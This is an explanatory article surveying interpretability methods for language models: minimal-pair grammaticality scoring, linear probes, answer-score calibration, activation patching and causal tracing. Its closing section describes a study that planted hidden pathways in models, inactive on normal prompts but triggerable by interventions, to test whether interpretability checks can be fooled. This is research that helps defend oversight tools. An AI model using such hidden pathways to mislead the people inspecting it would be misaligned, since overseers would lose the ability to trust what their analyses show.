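Linguists call two sentences a *minimal pair* when they differ by one word and only one is grammatical, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". To test a language model on a pair, a researcher adds up the log-probabilities of each sentence's tokens to get its *string log-probability*. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher string log-probability. BLiMP, an English benchmark, contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering phenomena such as subject–verb agreement.

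The model can pass the test without having learned what the word "grammatical" means. A linear probe is a second way to measure the same property, so researchers can compare the two measurements on the same sentences.

### Why the sentences come in pairs

A sentence can be improbable because it is ungrammatical or because few people would ever want to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a sentence s as

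P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

where m is the message, g is 1 if the speaker expresses it grammatically and 0 if not, and the sum runs over every m and g. Let ε be the small chance of an error and K the number of different errors the speaker could make. If s is the grammatical way to express m, and s′ differs from it by one error, then approximately

P(s) = (1 − ε) · P(m)
P(s′) = (1 − ε) · (ε/K) · P(m)

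and the log-probability difference is log(K/ε). The probability of the message cancels. With an error rate of 1% and 100 possible errors, the grammatical sentence leads by 9.2 nats. But if the ungrammatical sentence expressed a different message that was a million times more common, it would gain 13.8 nats and win.

A language model can give a grammatical sentence a lower probability than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Similarly, a model that gave a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" might still have learned the rule, since sentences about "he" are far more common than sentences about Cordelia.

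Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend on a shared message. The correlation generally weakened as the sentences diverged in meaning. Differences in log-probability also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

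Critics of the method object that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that knows grammar should have a probability threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues found no such threshold for the models they tested in English, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs, but when all the sentences were pooled, no scoring formula reached an AUC above 0.75.

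A model can rank every pair correctly and still have an AUC below 1. For example, if one pair has log-probabilities of −20 (grammatical) and −25 (ungrammatical) and another has −40 and −45, the model gets both pairs right. But the grammatical sentence at −40 scores below the ungrammatical one at −25, so only three of the four possible comparisons between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence are correct, and the AUC is 0.75. Failure to find a threshold that separates the two kinds of sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge, but it does mean that raw string probability can't serve as a grammaticality score for single sentences.

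### Length and word frequency

Every token adds a negative number to a sentence's string log-probability, so long sentences score low whether or not they are grammatical. A sentence of 10 tokens that average −3 nats scores −30, while one of 20 tokens that average −2.5 nats scores −50. Length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens, which gives the longer sentence the higher score.

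Dividing a sentence's total log-probability by its number of tokens corrects only for length. Rare words and unusual content still lower the average, and a single error affects the average less in a longer sentence. An error that lowers the total by 10 nats lowers the average by 1 nat over 10 tokens but by only 0.25 over 40. Normalisation can also reverse which sentence in a minimal pair scores higher, though only if the two have different numbers of tokens. For example, a grammatical sentence with a total of −20 over 5 tokens has a higher sum than an ungrammatical one with −22 over 6 tokens, but a lower average (−4.0 against −3.7).

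The *syntactic log-odds ratio*, or SLOR, corrects for word frequency as well:

SLOR(s) = (1/N) Σ [log p(wₙ | earlier tokens) − log p(wₙ)]

where N is the number of tokens and p(wₙ) is how often the token occurs in text generally. If "Cordelia" has a log-probability of −13 at the start of a sentence and −14 in text overall, it contributes +1. So does "He" at −4 and −5. The 9-nat advantage of the common word disappears.

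Averaging and SLOR consistently separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the other formulas Hu and colleagues tried, but still poorly. No fixed formula seems to suit every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, found that SLOR overcorrects for both length and frequency, and that larger models needed less adjustment for frequency because they are better at predicting rare words from context. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that SLOR did not perform well with its models, although earlier work had found it the best predictor of human judgments.

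### A probe trained on scrambled sentences

Hidden states might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than any such formula does. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained linear probes to find out. They wanted to keep the human-made benchmarks for testing, so they produced their own training data. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books as grammatical examples, and damaged each in one of three ways:

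- inserting 1 to 5 random words at random places
- deleting 1 to 5 words
- shuffling five neighbouring words

Deleting words turned "What is his usual food, Nelly?" into "What his , Nelly?" Some damaged sentences may still be grammatical, or may be odd only in meaning. To check, Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify a sample of 5,000 damaged sentences, and it labeled about 94% ungrammatical.

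Wang and colleagues probed six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a logistic probe on the hidden state at the sentence's last token, usually a full stop, using 80% of the data. They kept the layer whose probe had the highest AUC on the remaining 20%. The chosen layers were mostly near the middle of the network, ranging from layer 8 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B to layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. They used no benchmark sentences to train the probes or choose the layers.

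The baseline was each model's mean log-probability per token. The benchmarks were BLiMP, CoLA (single sentences marked acceptable or unacceptable) and SyntaxGym (sets of related sentences, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know" in place of "knows"). The table gives 95% intervals for the models with the largest and smallest gains on BLiMP.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B, log-probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, log-probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe |
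|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.80–0.81 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

On every test, the results went in the same direction for all six models. The probe's advantage on BLiMP was larger when the sentences were pooled than when they were paired. This fits Hu and colleagues' account that pairing cancels most of what makes log-probability a poor measure of grammar.

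Some types of sentence pair in BLiMP reverse the average result. On pairs that test agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and its noun, log-probability was right 98–99% of the time and the probes 90–98%. Log-probability also did better on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply. The probes did much better on words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context. They were right 80–91% of the time, compared with 67–72% for log-probability.

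Probes trained only on English also worked in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for log-probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, log-probability was more accurate than the probes in all four models tested.

Probes trained on scrambled text might respond to anything strange, not just to broken grammar. Wang and colleagues therefore tested them on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but only one is plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probes did substantially worse than log-probability on these pairs, which is good evidence that they aren't general detectors of unlikely text. This doesn't show that the network itself keeps grammar and plausibility apart, because the training labels favored probes that ignore plausibility.

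### Whether the probe just recovers log-probability

If the probe's score were log-probability in another form, the two would rank sentences in the same order. Wang and colleagues measured how closely the rankings agreed with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the six models, the correlation was 0.23–0.31 on BLiMP, 0.34–0.47 on CoLA and 0.09–0.30 on SyntaxGym.

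The probes must be picking up something other than log-probability, because they do better than log-probability on grammar and worse on plausibility. A probe that recovered log-probability with a lot of noise would do worse at everything. Low correlations with log-probability would not be enough to show this, since a noisy probe would also correlate weakly with it.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues retrained the probe with the sentence's mean log-probability as an extra input. Performance did not consistently improve on any benchmark. They conclude that log-probability adds little once the probe has the hidden state. This test is weak because the probe learned how much weight to give the new input from scrambled sentences. If the hidden state already separates those almost perfectly, the probe would learn to give log-probability little weight, even if it would have helped with the subtler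 errors in BLiMP. A fairer test would fit the weights of the two scores on some benchmark sentences and evaluate them on others.

In a third test, Wang and colleagues trained a linear regression on undamaged sentences only, to predict mean log-probability from the hidden state. On the benchmarks, the regression explained 51–68% of the variance when it used the last token's state, and 55–73% when it used every token's state to predict the average up to that point. A hidden state in the middle of the network therefore contains much information about the sentence's probability, and a linear readout can extract either that or a separate grammaticality score. The study did not alter any hidden states, so it does not show whether the models use the grammaticality direction when they predict text.

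### Parse trees and minimal pairs

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters and found no convincing sign that models whose hidden states score well under syntactic probes also do well on BLiMP. This seems to conflict with the previous result.

Their probes looked for parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The main one, the *structural probe*, learns a matrix B such that

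‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of the two words. Connecting the words that the probe places closest together gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of correct links in it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe on every layer, using parsed newspaper text, and kept the best layer of each model. They then compared its average score on BLiMP's grammatical sentences with the model's accuracy on the pairs. For models that predict text from left to right, that accuracy came from summed log-probabilities.

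Over the whole benchmark, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). Another probe, trained to find the word each word depends on, explained none of it. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only pronoun agreement showed a significant relationship, and all the models were close to 100% accurate on it. As a control, Agarwal and colleagues trained a probe to recover similarities in word meaning, with no syntax involved. This control probe's score significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which shows that a single correlation of this kind can easily mislead.

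They also checked whether the probe and the model were right on the same sentences. In "The guests who conceal every waiter donate", the choice between "donate" and "donates" depends on the link between "guests" and the verb, so one might expect a model to fail when the probe misses that link. For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40–60% of the time in three of four difficult sets. Two unrelated tests can agree that often by chance. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, they will agree in 58% of cases.

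The result across models is not very conclusive. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the slope, so a model whose probe recovers 10 points more of the tree might have BLiMP accuracy anywhere from slightly lower to 3 points higher. Most of the models also scored close to one another on both measures, with accuracies between roughly 78% and 86%, which leaves little variation to explain.

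### How both results can hold

Wang and colleagues trained their probes to detect whether a sentence is grammatical, whereas Agarwal and colleagues trained theirs to recover its structure. A hidden state might contain an accurate parse of "The guests donates" without encoding that the sentence is ungrammatical.

Wang and colleagues compare a probe with the model's probabilities within each model, and find that the probe better separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Agarwal and colleagues instead ask whether probe results predict probability results across models. A probe can outperform the probabilities in every model without predicting how the probability results vary from model to model.

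In Wang and colleagues' BLiMP results, the probe beat log-probability in all six models, but models with more accurate probes generally scored lower by log-probability. Ranked by probe accuracy on pairs, the order is Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-3-7B. The ranking by log-probability is essentially the reverse. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and several differ by only about a point, but using probe accuracy to predict which of these models would do best on minimal pairs by log-probability would have given the wrong answer.

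The studies' results may differ partly because one averaged log-probabilities and the other summed them. Wang and colleagues averaged them even for pairs, because they found that averaging worked better than summing, and obtained accuracies of 75–80%. Agarwal and colleagues summed them and obtained somewhat higher accuracies, on a set of models that only partly overlapped. Some of the probe's advantage on pairs may therefore be due to a weak baseline. A weak baseline of this kind can't explain the probe's advantage on single sentences, where averaging improves the accuracy of log-probability.

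Agarwal and colleagues' result is a good reason not to rank models by probe accuracy. They suggest it also makes it unnecessary to ask whether models use the parse trees that probes find, but the result doesn't rule out that they do. Even if all 32 models represented trees well enough for BLiMP and used them, their accuracy could still differ for other reasons, such as how well each model has learned particular verbs. Only an intervention on the hidden states can test whether models use the trees.

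### When every answer is "unknown"

Log-probabilities can also fail as a readout when used to score answers to questions. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) studied logic problems whose answer is true, false or unknown. A typical problem contains facts such as "Every marn is a pavo" and asks whether Ivo is bright. The prompt ends with an opening answer tag, and each answer's score is the summed log-probability of the answer word and the closing tag.

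These scores *collapsed*, meaning that one label scored highest on nearly every problem. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, gave "unknown" the highest score on 999 of 1,000 problems. Since each label was correct a third of the time, its accuracy was at chance, 33.3%. Averaging the log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them changed nothing, so label length was not the cause.

Yan and colleagues compared several readouts on problems that were worded differently from those used to train the probes.

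| Readout | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe just after the opening tag | 66.1% | 77.4% | 83.0% |
| Logits of the three labels at the same position | 33.3% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| Log-probability of the full answer | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Full answer after correction | 38.1% | 57.0% | 60.2% |

In the two larger models, accuracy drops twice. First, the unembedding captures only part of the information the probe finds. Then the tokens after the first one shift almost every decision towards "unknown". In the smallest model, the label logits have already collapsed.

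The correction in the last row adds a separate constant to each label's score and uses the same constants for every question. Only differences between scores matter, so one constant can stay at zero, which leaves two to choose. Yan and colleagues chose them on a separate set of problems, without looking at the correct answers, so that the model would give each label about a third of the time. On one problem whose right answer was "true", "unknown" led at first with a score of −3.49, against −5.89 for "true". The correction added 3.25 to the score for "true", 1.55 to "false" and nothing to "unknown". This raised "true" to −2.64, 0.85 nats ahead of "unknown", and left "false" in last place.

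Balancing the labels with two fitted constants raised accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, from 33.3% to 65.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 33.4% to 67.8% for the 9-billion-parameter one. Fitting two constants can't teach a model logic, and accuracy would have stayed at a third if the scores contained no information about individual problems. Across the four tasks, the gains reported for these two models ranged from 9 to 34 points, with constants mostly fitted to 1,000 problems. Fitting them to only 25 problems still raised accuracy by more than 20 points on average on ProofWriter and the artificial problems.

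Yan and colleagues shuffled the corrected answers among the problems to confirm that the gain didn't come from balanced labels alone. On ProofWriter problems that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong, the unshuffled answers were 29 and 31 points more accurate than the shuffled ones, so the scores contained some evidence about each problem. Villuri and colleagues found a similar result when they adjusted a single threshold.

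The method assumes that the researcher knows how common each label is, and all the test sets were balanced. It raised accuracy by 20 points for OLMo-2-1B and 14 for Llama-3.1-8B on ProofWriter, but had no reliable effect on two Pythia models. The experiments support the claim that the scores rank the labels better than the raw choices suggest. Yan and colleagues go further and describe the recovered answers as intact reasoning that the models fail to express. For the two larger models, even the corrected scores were about 20 points less accurate than the probes.

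### One answer in several wordings

Part of that remaining gap may come from *surface-form competition*, which Yan and colleagues mention, citing Holtzman and colleagues (2021). A model divides its probability for an answer among all the ways of wording it, so each wording of a correct answer can get a lower probability than a wrong answer that has only one wording.

Suppose a question asks what people usually sit on in a living room, and the options are "sofa" and "bench". The model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.30, "couch" 0.28, "settee" 0.05 and "bench" 0.32. The three words for a sofa have a total probability of 0.63, but "bench" still scores higher when only the two options are compared, with a log-probability of −1.14 against −1.20 for "sofa".

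If all the wordings can be listed, the problem can be fixed by adding their probabilities before taking the logarithm. "Sofa" and its synonyms then score log 0.63 = −0.46, well above the other answers. The competition entry that summed five spellings of "True" did this for variations in capitals and spaces. Longer answers have too many wordings to list. Length normalisation doesn't help, because it adjusts for the number of tokens in each wording, not the number of wordings that share the probability.

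Adding a constant to each label's log-probability can correct for competition from other wordings only if the competition lowers that label's log-probability by the same amount on every question. A linear probe avoids this problem because its classes are the answers themselves, whatever words the model would use for them. Minimal pairs mostly avoid it too. "The cats licked themselves" and its ungrammatical counterpart both compete with every other way of describing the scene, so the loss mostly cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from the other, as does the probability of the message.

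## Replacing internal states with those from another input

Activation patching can test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, such as grammaticality, which Wang and colleagues decoded. The researcher copies a hidden state from the model's run on one input into its run on another and measures how much the output changes.

### One state at a time

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

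1. Run the model on the first prompt and save its hidden states. In this *clean run*, record the log-probability of "Rome" minus that of "Paris".
2. Run the model on the second prompt and record the same difference. This is the *changed run*.
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and one position, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the difference once more, and repeat for other layers and positions.

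The score is the share of the original effect that the copied state restores:

(D_patched − D_changed) / (D_clean − D_changed)

Suppose the log-probability of "Rome" minus that of "Paris" is 3 nats in the clean run, −1 in the changed run and 2 after patching. The copied state has restored (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75% of the effect. "Rome" is about 20 times as probable as "Paris" in the clean run, 0.37 times as probable in the changed run and 7.4 times as probable after patching. Scores can fall below 0% or above 100%. For example, a patch that lowered the difference to −2 would score −25%.

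Some scores are known in advance. If the prompts differ in one token, copying that token's vector before the first layer restores 100%, because every later computation then matches the clean run. Copying the final state at the last position also restores 100%. The informative scores come from the layers in between, where the effect moves from the changed token's position to the last one. The state after layer 20 also carries what earlier layers wrote, so a high score there doesn't show that layer 20 produced the effect. A sudden rise in the score from one layer to the next is better evidence, like the jump that Zhou and colleagues found at layer 27 of their vision-language model.

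Patching needs neither labelled examples nor a readout direction, so it can detect information that a linear probe can't separate and the unembedding can't decode. But it reveals less about what that information is. A high score means only that the state carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. When the Colosseum prompt is paired with the Louvre prompt, the difference concerns the landmark, whereas pairing it with its own Italian translation would make the difference concern the language. Patching doesn't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts.

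### Components that depend on each other

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying states from the changed run into the clean one to see which ones break the answer. The two directions can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda treat patching clean states into the changed run as a test of whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it.

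Suppose the log-probability difference is 3 when components A and B both have their clean values, and −1 otherwise. Copying either component's clean value into the changed run restores nothing, because the other component still has its changed value. But copying either one's changed value into the clean run removes the whole effect. Now suppose one clean value is enough to make the difference 3. Copying either component's clean value into the changed run then restores 100% of the effect, and copying just one changed value into the clean run has no effect. The separate restoration scores add up to 0% in the first case and 200% in the second, so they aren't shares of a fixed total.

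*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats this as a general property of patching. A component's measured effect includes *interaction effects*, which depend on the states of other components and grow with the distance between the clean and patched states. In a well-studied mechanism of GPT-2, these effects made some components look unimportant and others look more important than they were.

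Real models often resemble the second case. When a researcher disables an attention head that supports the right answer, other heads may partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation recovered about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally adds 2 nats to the difference would then appear to add only 0.6. Compensation of this size rarely hides an important component completely, but it makes rankings of components unreliable.

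### From random noise to matched prompts

Researchers had already studied how parts of language models mediate their outputs. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the layer-by-layer form of patching, which they called *causal tracing*. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose continuation is "Seattle". They then ran the same prompt with random noise added to the word vectors of its subject, and restored one internal state at a time from the run without noise.

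Meng and colleagues scored each patch by the raw probability of the right answer. The noise lowered it by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt necessarily mattered too, but the strong effect in the middle layers at the subject was a new finding.

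Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

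Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment but swapped the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. This largely removed the clear feed-forward peak around layer 16, which was two to five times as high with noise.

Noise may exaggerate the peak because it puts the model into states that it never encountered in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on normal sentences they give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names reverses their roles, but the heads otherwise behave the same way. After noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the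 outputs of earlier heads that control these ones recovered 104% of the log-probability difference after a swap but only 49% after noise. A patch can't fully restore the answer if the noise has also damaged the mechanism that reads the patched state.

Restoring the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, also inflated the peak. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise and measured raw probability, the peak from restoring a window of layers was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend patching single layers first and treating a window's effect as a property of the whole group.

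The strength of the evidence for a middle-layer site depends heavily on how the researcher damages the prompt, but these results don't refute Meng and colleagues' account of where facts are recalled. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks, swapped prompts gave the sharper peak. Later work mostly uses matched prompts, which also provide the second answer needed to calculate a log-probability difference.

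### Three scores and three rankings

The choice of score can change which position seems most important. Zhang and Nanda added up the feed-forward effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. When they swapped the subject for another, the ratio was 4.33 for raw probability and 1.22 for the logit difference, which equals the log-probability difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens therefore had a larger total effect than the last token, where Meng and colleagues had located the recall of facts.

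On any single prompt, probability and log-probability rank the layers in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does. They can give different rankings when a researcher averages over prompts. The made-up example below has two prompts and patches at three layers. Each pair of numbers gives the probability of the right answer, then the probability of the wrong one.

| Patched layer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean gain in probability | Mean gain in log-probability | Mean gain in log-probability difference |
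|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.04 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.04 | **0.200** | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.045 | **1.15** | 0 |
| 30 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.35 | **1.50** |

Each score ranks a different layer first. Layer 10 ranks first by raw probability, because tripling a probability of 0.20 adds far more than multiplying 0.01 by ten. Layer 20 ranks first by log-probability, because the right answer's probability grows by the largest factor there. But the patch at layer 20 also makes the wrong answer ten times as likely, so it doesn't help the model choose between them, and the log-probability difference stays the same. Layer 30 ranks first by that difference, mainly because the patch there makes the wrong answer much less likely.

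Heimersheim and Nanda trust the log-probability difference most. Layers add their updates to the hidden state, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the difference, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

Raw probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment with names, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after the swap, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Raw probability missed one of two heads known to work against the right answer, while the difference detected both.

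The log-probability difference can rise even when a patch restores no knowledge. In the worked example, the changed run favours the wrong answer by 1 nat, so a patch that broke the model and left both answers equally likely would bring the difference to 0 and score 25%. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately guards against this. It would also show that the gain at layer 30 comes mostly from a fall in the wrong answer's log-probability.

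### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Patching and probing are easier to compare on a task whose intermediate results are known. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow a sequence of up to 100 reshuffles of three or five objects and to give the arrangement after each one. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M. Every reshuffle is a combination of swaps, and its *parity* is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of the final arrangement depends only on whether the number of odd reshuffles is even or odd.

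At each layer, Li and colleagues trained one linear probe on the last position's hidden state to predict the arrangement and another to predict its parity. For patching, they changed only the first reshuffle in a sequence. Then, one layer at a time, they copied back the clean states of every position from the start up to some point. Their formula scores a patch by the share of the log-probability difference it restores, as in the worked example, with the most likely arrangement in each run as the two answers. However, in the caption to their main patching results, they describe the values as probabilities of the right arrangement, so it isn't certain which quantity those results show.

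In the early layers, restoring the hidden states in a short stretch at the start of the sequence brought back the right answer. The stretch had to be exponentially longer at deeper layers. This would be expected if each layer combined neighbouring results in pairs, so that a hidden state covered two reshuffles after one layer, four after two and 128 after seven. If the model simulated one reshuffle per layer, the stretch would instead grow by one position per layer. The accuracy of the arrangement probe also rose roughly exponentially with depth, which broadly agrees with this result.

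Some of the models worked out the parity of the final arrangement first and the rest of the arrangement afterwards. Three objects have six arrangements, three of each parity, so a probe that could read only the parity from the hidden state would give the right arrangement a probability of one third. The probe did so from about layer 2 of these models. To find the layer where the model computes parity, Li and colleagues patched pairs of sequences whose final arrangements had opposite parities. Restoring the hidden states at the start of the sequence gave an answer with the right parity in early layers and the wrong parity in later ones, with the change at roughly layers 3 to 5.

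Parity became decodable one to three layers before patching at other positions stopped affecting it. One possible reason is that the last position already holds a good estimate by layer 2, but later layers still use information from other positions to finalize it. The gap is too small to support a strong conclusion. Both depths are approximate, and elsewhere the paper gives layer 3 as a typical layer at which probes find parity, so there may be no gap at all.

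The mismatch is sharper in the other models, which didn't compute parity first. In the examples shown, no linear probe could recover parity at any layer, although the models gave the right arrangement and the arrangement determines the parity. This could happen if, for example, the six arrangements lie at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even ones alternating. A straight line can separate any single corner from the rest, but no line can separate the three odd corners from the three even ones, so a linear probe would identify every arrangement and still fail on parity.

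The failed probe doesn't show whether these models computed parity in some nonlinear form, but patching provides better evidence. Restoring the start of the sequence had the same pattern of effects whether or not the two arrangements differed in parity, so the models don't seem to have computed parity as a separate step. Li and colleagues add that such patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm, and that the models' actual mechanisms are probably more complex.

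### Following a walk hop by hop

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, October 2026) applied linear probes, the logit lens and patching to the same small models. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model must name the node where the walk ends. Training never rewards the model for naming the nodes in between.

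The study is mainly about *looped* transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. Its main model runs a block of four layers eight times, for 32 layers of computation. The comparison model has 32 separate layers.

For every layer and every node on the walk, Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer. To compute selectivity, they trained control probes on shuffled labels, and counted a node as found once its selectivity reached 0.5. The control probes never exceeded an accuracy of 0.19, and guessing gives 0.06, so in practice a probe needed an accuracy between 0.56 and 0.69 to reach the threshold. Shuffled labels are a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because they contain no rule that a probe could memorise and apply to new examples.

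The table shows where the probes first found each node on four-hop walks, with the range over three training runs of each model at the same learning rate.

| Model | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Layers 7–8 | 10–13 | 12–20 | 16–24 |
| 32 separate layers | Layers 17–26 | 25–28 | 29–32 | 30–31 |

The walk becomes decodable gradually in the looped model's hidden states, but mostly in the last few layers of the ordinary model. In one run of the ordinary model, the answer became decodable one layer earlier than the third node did.

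Sesodia and colleagues applied the logit lens by stopping the loop early and measuring the probability of each node's full written answer, including the end mark. A node such as 11 has two digits, so its score is the product of three probabilities. Scoring only the first digit would have confused node 11 with nodes 1, 10 and 12. They report these probabilities without taking logarithms.

On eight-hop walks, in one run of the main looped model, the lens read the fourth node after the fourth pass through the block and the next node after each further pass, up to the seventh (layers 16, 20, 24 and 28). The probability rose from 0.53 for the fourth node to 1.00 for the seventh. The probes advanced at roughly the same pace, so any gap between the lens and the probes was probably within one pass, or four layers.

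In the other two runs shown, the probes could still decode the intermediate nodes, but the lens decoded only the final answer, and it didn't reach 90% accuracy on that until the last pass. So there is no gap in layers to measure for the intermediate nodes. In the run where the lens worked, the probability it gave each node dropped to 0.10 or less as soon as the walk moved on. Probes could still decode such nodes fairly well for about two more passes.

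The gap for the final answer can be measured in a second looped model, which runs a two-layer block 16 times. In one run, the probes detected the answer by the tenth pass, and the lens reached 90% accuracy after the thirteenth, three passes (six layers) later. Part of this gap may come from the lens's stricter threshold. The model from this run gave the right answer 99% of the time, although the probes never detected nodes two to seven. It either reached the answer by a different route or encoded those nodes in a form that neither method could detect.

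Sesodia and colleagues used pairs of six-hop prompts with the same cycle but different starting nodes. After a chosen pass, they copied the states at two positions, just before the answer and at its first digit, from one prompt (the donor) to the other. They measured the share of answers that matched the donor's, rather than a log-probability difference. In two of the three main runs, every answer matched the donor's when they patched after the second pass, at layer 8. In the third, this happened only when they patched after the sixth pass, at layer 24.

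The result shows that, from the second pass onward in most runs, the copied states contained everything about the starting node that the answer depended on. Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model uses the sequence of nodes that the probes found, but the copied states would also have passed this test if they had stored only the donor's starting node or an early version of its final answer.

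A stricter experiment used a donor prompt with the same starting node as the receiving prompt but a different cycle. If the copied state holds the current node and later passes step forward from it, the model should finish the walk on the receiving prompt's cycle. Only one of five runs did this more often than chance, and it did so in at most 19% of answers, compared with 6% for guessing. The causal evidence for a hop-by-hop walk is therefore much weaker than the evidence from probes.

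### States that do not fit the new run

The failure of the stricter test is hard to interpret because the copied state may not have been compatible with the prompt it was copied into. A model might represent the current node partly by where its link appears in the shuffled list. In a prompt with a different list, that position would correspond to the wrong link. The patch would then fail even if the model steps from node to node.

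The same problem can also make a patch succeed for the wrong reason. A copied state is normal in its original run, but its combination with the states around it may never occur on a real input. Methods that construct a new state instead of copying one may produce a state that is itself abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three such methods, including a simple shift along the average difference between two groups, and found that each produced states outside the model's normal range. The later layers may respond to an abnormal state through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

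In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could switch a pathway off to check whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

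On sentences where the model had to choose between "he" and "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to leave the hidden state closer to normal states than genuine successes did, by two common measures of distance. One might have expected these suspicious interventions to move the hidden state further from normal.

In a better test, Liu and Chen limited each feed-forward unit in the later layers to the values it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. In the original models, without planted pathways, this test flagged none of the successful patches that copied a complete state, which is reassuring for the basic method, at least on simple choices such as "is" or "are". In the altered models, they instead trained an algorithm to find an effective direction to swap, and 81–100% of its successes on the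 pronoun task relied on planted pathways of the kinds this test could detect.

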